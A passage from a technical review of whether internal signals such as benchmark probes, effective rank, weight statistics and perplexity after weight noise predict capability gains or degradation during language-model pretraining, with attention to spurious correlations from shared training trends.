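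A researcher could also check whether the probe's prediction rose for questions that an early checkpoint failed and a later one solved, and fell for questions that the model stopped solving. A probe that had learned only each question's fixed difficulty would do no better than chance. Ai2's evaluation tool *olmo eval* already matches the results of two checkpoints question by question, so the data would be easy to collect.

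### The noise test

Liu and colleagues did test whether the average prediction falls when a model gets worse. They took the 7-billion-parameter model at step 800,000 and added random noise to its weights, with a standard deviation of 10% or 20% of the weights' typical size. The scores below are averages over all the questions in the six benchmarks, and the AUROC is for the probe trained at that step:

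| Checkpoint | Actual score | Predicted score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% | 0.789 |
| 10% noise | 45.9% | 50.4% | 0.776 |
| 20% noise | 29.2% | 45.6% | 0.760 |

The predicted scores fell in the right order, so the probe can't have learned only a fixed difficulty for each question. But they fell by only about 30% as much as the actual scores at both noise levels. With 10% noise, the predicted score was still higher than the undamaged model's actual score. With 20% noise, the model lost two-fifths of its accuracy but the AUROC barely changed, so AUROC is a poor measure of a model's overall performance.

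The probe's error at the higher noise level is especially large given the mix of questions. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, far more than the other benchmarks combined, and guessing would score about 25% on it. The damaged model may therefore have done little better than guessing on most questions, but the probe predicted a score of nearly 46%.

One likely reason is that errors accumulate as a model writes an answer, while the probe uses only the hidden states for the question. In the earlier ten-step problem, the score falls from 48% to 28% when the chance of getting each step right falls from 0.93 to 0.88. A small change in the hidden states could therefore accompany a large change in the score.

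Liu and colleagues conclude that the probe takes little compute and can be run often to warn of "substantial model degradation". This use is reasonable because a developer who sees the prediction drop can run the full benchmark to find out how serious the problem is. Random noise is very different from learning, so the test doesn't show how the probe would respond to an improvement. If it responded as weakly as it did to noise, a ten-point gain would appear as a three-point gain, not much more than the probe's 1.8-point error on the original checkpoint.

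### Dependence on the benchmark

With the probe, a developer doesn't have to generate answers at later checkpoints, but training the probe still requires questions with known answers and a way to grade the model's attempts. The probe therefore can't be trained for an ability that has no benchmark.

The method also needs a checkpoint that sometimes answers correctly. *No Answer Needed* (2025), which predicts correctness with linear probes, uses datasets on which models score in the middle of the range, so that the probes have enough correct and incorrect answers to learn from. It also avoids multiple-choice questions because lucky guesses would bias the results. These requirements make it hard to detect when an ability first appears. While Du and colleagues' models were still at chance, a probe would have had almost no correct answers to learn from on GSM8K, and most of the correct answers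 on MMLU would have been lucky guesses.

A developer could train a probe on a later checkpoint and apply it to earlier ones, but Liu and colleagues tested transfer only from earlier to later checkpoints. Their first base checkpoint, at step 200,000 of 1.4 million, comes after many of the circuits described above have typically formed.

They also suggest that developers could train the probe on the same questions they use for monitoring, because it only has to work on those questions. This would reduce the setup time and could make the ranking more accurate. But the probe could also more easily memorize how often the first checkpoint solved each question. A probe that did only this would predict nearly the same score at every later checkpoint, however much the model improved.

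Even a perfectly accurate probe would not separate memorization from generalization, because the benchmark it predicts does not separate them. It would predict success on a leaked mathematics problem whether the model recalls the answer or works it out. A developer could pair each problem with a version that uses different numbers and train the probe to predict success on both. That target would be closer to generalization but would require a new benchmark and roughly twice as many answers.

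## Do the signals predict more than elapsed training does?

Most of the proposed signals drift in one direction for long stretches of pretraining, and so do benchmark scores. Two such quantities will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. A developer always knows how many steps a run has completed, so a signal is worth computing only if it predicts something that the step number doesn't. Few of the studies described above checked this. Researchers have applied similar checks to other measures of generalization, and many of these measures failed, although a few did fairly well.

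### Why unrelated series correlate

Suppose a developer records test accuracy and an internal signal at six evenly spaced checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 40 | 41 | 46 | 49 | 54 | 55 |
| Signal | 20 | 25 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| Change in accuracy | | +1 | +5 | +3 | +5 | +1 |
| Change in signal | | +5 | +5 | +3 | +1 | +1 |

The correlation between accuracy and the signal is 0.94, but the correlation between their changes is exactly zero. The two series share only an upward trend. The checkpoint number has a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy, so it would have been a better predictor than the signal. Rank correlation doesn't avoid this problem, because it is 1 for any two series that rise at every checkpoint, as these do.

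The statistician Udny Yule described this problem in 1926. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) reanalyses his best-known example, a correlation of 0.95 between the Church of England's share of marriages and the death rate in England and Wales from 1866 to 1911. Yule also found large correlations between independent random walks, which have no built-in direction. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) extends the analysis to rank correlations.

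Saving more checkpoints doesn't solve the problem. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) cites simulations of 1,000 pairs of independent 500-step walks, in which a correlation measure designed to detect non-linear relationships still took substantial values. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) warns that the correlation between two random walks can't be used to test whether they are independent. But for independent series that keep returning to a fixed average, the correlation approaches zero as the series get longer. Comparing changes between checkpoints is therefore safer than comparing levels.

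The routing results for OLMoE look like a case of shared trends. Li and colleagues compared their two pathway metrics with several losses but not with the step number. In three of the four domains, the two metrics' rank correlations with accuracy were the same size. This would happen if both metrics moved in only one direction during training and accuracy was tied at two checkpoints. In that case, the step number's rank correlation with accuracy would also have been the same size.

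Comparing changes has a drawback, because it removes the long-term rise in accuracy but keeps the noise. On HumanEval, the difference between two checkpoints' scores can have a standard error of about 5.5 points. If the true gains between checkpoints varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, even a perfect signal would have an expected correlation with the measured gains of only about

2 / √(2² + 5.5²) = 0.34

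Six checkpoints are too few to distinguish this from zero. The comparison therefore works better with a smoother measure of success, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.

### Comparing runs at equal step or equal loss

A more direct remedy is to train several models and compare them at the same step, so that the step number can't explain why one does better. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

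Comparing runs at equal loss is a stricter test, since Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes had similar benchmark scores when their losses matched. Cheng and colleagues' experiment roughly satisfied both conditions, and the best of their four models had the lowest RankMe. But with four models, the best one would have the lowest RankMe by chance one time in four.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger controlled comparison on image classifiers. They trained more than 10,000 networks and tested over 40 measures that might predict the gap between training and test accuracy. Their main experiment covered all 2,187 combinations of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, with three values for each. They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise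 differences in that loss alone could have predicted much of the gap.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* scored each measure by the share of pairs of networks it ranked correctly by generalization minus the share it ranked incorrectly, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect measure gives 1. It also calculated a controlled score, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over all seven settings. A hypothetical measure that detects only a network's depth would have an overall score of 0.36 but a controlled score of 0.11. The path norm had an overall score of 0.37 and a controlled score of 0.31. The overall score therefore can't distinguish a useful measure from one that only reflects depth. Similarly, in a single pretraining run, a signal that only reflects the step number can appear to predict generalization.

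Some measures failed. The product of the layers' largest singular values scored −0.54 overall, so it usually ranked networks in the wrong order. The best measures were based on sharpness, meaning how little the weights have to change before the training error rises. One of these scored 0.48 overall and 0.52 with controls.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that even controlled averages can hide failures. The study tested 24 measures on pairs of settings that differed in one respect, with ten random seeds for each. Each measure had at least one pair for which it predicted the wrong direction of change every time. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths showed a difference in generalization larger than the noise.

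Judging a measure by its worst case is harsh, and a developer might be satisfied with a signal that works for one family of models. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have a limited scope, and most of their measures did predict the effect of adding training data. Both studies also examined networks only at the end of training, so a signal might still show when a change happens within one run. But the studies give good reason not to trust a correlation from a single run. Another reason is that Kulkarni and colleagues found that the link between effective rank and loss in language models nearly vanished once they held the training settings constant.

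### Repeated runs with different seeds

Developers rarely pretrain a large model twice, so the best public data on repeated runs come from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia suite, which now has ten runs at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differ only in their starting weights and the order and packing of the training text.

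They summarized each checkpoint with statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and the spread of their singular values. A hidden Markov model, which divides a sequence into a small number of states, then assigned each checkpoint to one of five. In the 160-million-parameter models, the state changed at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with a spread across seeds of at most 1,600 steps. The step number therefore predicts these changes almost perfectly.

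This makes it harder to use such states to tell when a model gains new abilities. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests of Pythia models of these sizes, different runs learned narrow skills at very different steps. A state that begins at nearly the same step in every run can't explain why one run learned a skill much earlier than another. Van der Wal and colleagues acknowledge that early state changes may be too consistent to show a connection with circuits.

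The states were more informative about runs that went wrong. Two of the ten largest models had spikes in their loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Both entered the third state too early and never made the normal transition to the fourth. These deviations were visible long before the models' benchmark scores fell. A regression on the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the ten models.

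That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the regression has four free predictors for ten runs. Even unrelated predictors would explain about 4/9, or 44%, of the variation on average. Much of the variation also comes from the two failed runs. For models with 70 and 160 million parameters, which had no such failures, the regression explained 41% and 3%, no better than chance. Predictions from partial runs were unreliable until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, when stopping a bad run would save little.

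In a stronger design, researchers would use earlier runs to choose the texts, formula and threshold before a new run begins, then predict when a skill will appear in it. If the skill appeared at steps 8,000, 10,000 and 15,000 in three earlier runs, a forecast based only on elapsed training would be the average, step 11,000, and forecasts based on the signal would have to be closer on average than that one. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* did something similar for small networks, but none of the pretraining studies described here did.

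Liu and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because they trained each probe before applying it to later checkpoints. But they didn't compare their probes with the simplest baseline, which assumes that every test question keeps its earlier success rate. This baseline would need only one full evaluation, far less work than setting up a probe, and a probe that predicts no better than the baseline adds little.

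### Accuracy before memorization

Some of the best evidence across runs comes from fine-tuning. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K and MATH, varying the learning rate, the number of passes and the amount of data. Several models reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training questions but differed widely in accuracy on new ones.

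Kang and colleagues use the fact that a mathematics problem has one correct answer but many valid solutions. They count a training question as memorized once the model's perplexity on the reference solution falls below a threshold. For each question, they then calculate

pre-memorization accuracy = the smaller of (best accuracy so far while not memorized) and (current accuracy)

Suppose the model's accuracy on a question is 20%, 60%, 100% and 100% after each of four passes, and it memorizes the solution during the third pass. The pre-memorization accuracy after the fourth pass is 60%. If the model had never answered correctly before memorizing the solution, the figure would be 0%.

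Averaged over the training questions, pre-memorization accuracy closely matched test accuracy. For Llama, it explained 94% of the variation in test accuracy on GSM8K and 95% on MATH; for Gemma, it explained 97% and 88%. It also tracked differences between runs with different learning rates and amounts of data, so a shared trend within one run can't easily account for the match. The measure worked for individual questions too. When Kang and colleagues added a harmless opening such as "First" to the solution, accuracy dropped much more on questions with low pre-memorization accuracy. Choosing additional training data to resemble those questions made learning 1.5 to 2 times as data-efficient as adding random examples.

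A simple reason for the close match is that a question the model has not yet memorized is almost like a new one. This also shows why the measure doesn't transfer to pretraining. On a first pass over web text, nearly every passage is new, and most have no final answer that can be right even when the wording differs from the original. Kang and colleagues also drew their test questions from the same source as the training questions, whereas benchmarks for pretrained models often differ greatly from the training text.

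The measure comes from the model's graded answers, so it isn't an internal signal. Kang and colleagues also tried a range of memorization thresholds for each model and task and chose the one that best matched test accuracy. Keeping that threshold fixed across runs reduces the risk of overfitting, but choosing one for a new task would still require some test scores.

### When longer pretraining does harm

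A useful signal should also show when further training makes a model worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. But after instruction tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint performed about as well as the one from 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't find it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

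They attribute the decline to growing sensitivity to changes in the weights. To test this, they pretrained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run so that the checkpoints would be comparable. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model was trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity.

Suppose the base perplexity at four budgets is 20, 18, 17 and 16.5, and the noise raises it by 0.5, 1, 1.8 and 3. The perplexity after adding noise is then 20.5, 19, 18.8 and 19.5, so it gets worse after the third budget even though the base model is still improving. With more noise, the turning point comes sooner. The step at which overtraining begins therefore depends on how much the developer plans to change the model afterwards.

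Sensitivity rises steadily, so it can't show on its own when the reversal happens, but perplexity after adding noise falls and then rises. A developer could measure this perplexity at each checkpoint with a few passes over ordinary text. In the small models, it changed direction when nothing in the step number or the base model's loss indicated a coming reversal, which few of the other signals have done.

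Effective rank is a less convincing warning sign. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each OLMo 2 1B checkpoint on different instruction data and had a language model compare their answers. As pretraining continued, RankMe, a measure of effective rank, rose and the first copy's win rate fell from 14% to 9%. They link this pattern to overtraining. But both quantities trend with training time, and the win rate would also fall if the second copy improved. They describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

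The learning-rate schedule probably explains part of the growing sensitivity. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measured how much random noise in the weights changed the predictions of five language models, and argues that lowering the learning rate increases this sensitivity. Fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B changed its hidden states by about the same amount at every checkpoint until the developers began lowering the learning rate, and by much more after that. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that lowering the learning rate improves pretraining metrics but worsens later adaptation. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues' small models all finished at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained for longer were more sensitive.

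Researchers have also tried to change the signal directly. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used an optimizer that seeks weights that tolerate small changes. In 60-million-parameter models, both this optimizer and a higher peak learning rate reduced sharpness along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. The paper reports that the resulting models forget less, which is better evidence that sharpness matters than a correlation would be. Jiang and colleagues caution that such interventions can also change training in other ways, so the measured quantity may not have caused the effect. A signal can be useful for monitoring without being a cause, but a causal signal is more likely to keep working when the data or architecture changes.

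### The signals side by side

The table compares the main proposals. "Largest model" means the largest one that researchers followed through training, unless the entry says otherwise.

| Signal | Data and labels | Architecture | Cost | Largest model | Live use or hindsight | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | Arithmetic problems and a known algorithm | Small transformers | Low | One-layer transformer | Hindsight | It fell before the jump in all five of Nanda and colleagues' runs |
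| Pathway distance and consistency | Text from one domain, no labels | MoE | One pass over the text | OLMoE, 6.9 billion parameters | Hindsight as published | Li and colleagues saw the same trends in a second model |
| RankMe and α | About 10,000 texts, no labels | Any | One pass over up to 7.7 million tokens | Pythia, 12 billion | Live, but a peak is clear only later | Li and colleagues found the same phases in two model families |
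| Optimality (expressivity / complexity) | Web text, no labels | Any | One pass over the text | OLMo 2, 32 billion | Live | Rank correlation of 0.52 with benchmarks across 47 finished models |
| LLC | Text, no labels | Any | Gradients on up to 410 million tokens | 3-million-parameter language model | Mostly hindsight | Hoogland and colleagues found the same four stages in five runs |
| Weight spectra | None | Any | Very low | Translation transformers | Live | Yang and colleagues' best measures followed quality even in overfitting runs |
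| Weight-statistic states | Checkpoints from several runs | Any | Low | Pythia, 410 million | Mostly hindsight | van der Wal and colleagues found early deviations in two failed runs |
| Induction-head score | Repeated random tokens | Transformers | Very low | OLMoE, 6.9 billion | Live | Olsson and colleagues changed the mechanism and in-context learning followed |
| Crosscoder features | Text run through every checkpoint | Any | Very high | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Hindsight | Removing a few tens of features disrupted verb agreement |
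| Benchmark probe | Graded answers from one checkpoint | Tested on dense models | 8.4 hours, then 0.05 per checkpoint | Olmo 3, 32 billion | Live after set-up | Liu and colleagues' probes still ranked questions well at later checkpoints |
| Pre-memorization accuracy | Graded answers to training questions | Any, with repeated passes | Repeated sampling | Gemma 2, 9 billion (fine-tuning) | Live once the threshold is set | Kang and colleagues explained 88–97% of the variation in test accuracy |
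| Perplexity after weight noise | Text, no labels | Any | A few passes over the text | 90 million in controlled runs | Live | Springer and colleagues saw it rise while the base model improved |

In Pythia models, the signals coincide most closely at the first major change, at about step 1,000 (2 billion tokens). Induction heads appear around then, and most learned features begin to form. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of every size and random seed they tested also begin to give non-random answers at about this step. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form after a similar number of tokens in other models, so the timing isn't unique to Pythia.

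The training schedule may explain part of this agreement. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for linguistic information, such as parts of speech, and measured how far the relevant directions in the hidden states moved between checkpoints. The movement roughly followed the learning rate, peaking around step 2,000, when the learning rate stopped rising, and then declining. Training the same models with a much longer initial rise in the learning rate would show whether the other changes also happen later.

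After step 1,000, the signals no longer change together. The linguistic information settles at about step 10,000, function-vector heads appear at about step 16,000, and most of the improvement on trivia questions comes later, as effective rank falls. In OLMoE, induction heads were already present at the first public checkpoint, but the balance of expert use and the pathway distance changed direction much later and at different times from each other. These dates are compatible because copying from context, inferring a task from examples and recalling facts are different abilities.

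Even models at the same stage of training can have learned different things. van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models that differed only in their random seed, scoring agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, probably because the models all began with the same wrong default answers. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there for the rest of training.
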